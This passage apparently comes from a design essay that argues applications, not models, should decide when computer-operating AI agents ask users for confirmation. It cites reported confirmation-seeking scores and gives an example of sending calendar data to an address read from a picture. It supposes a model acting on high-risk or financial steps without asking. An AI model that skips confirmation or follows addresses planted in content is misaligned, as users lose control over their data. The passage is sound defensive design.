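The application, rather than the model, should also decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial actions, 0.99 for high-risk actions and 0.93 in general on seeking confirmation when operating a computer, though Tabbit labels its figures as unverified. If these scores are the shares of cases handled correctly, a model left to decide would sometimes fail to ask.

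Asking the user less often makes each question more useful. The application could let the assistant read the programme and compare the times, and ask the user only before the assistant sends calendar data to an address that came from the picture.
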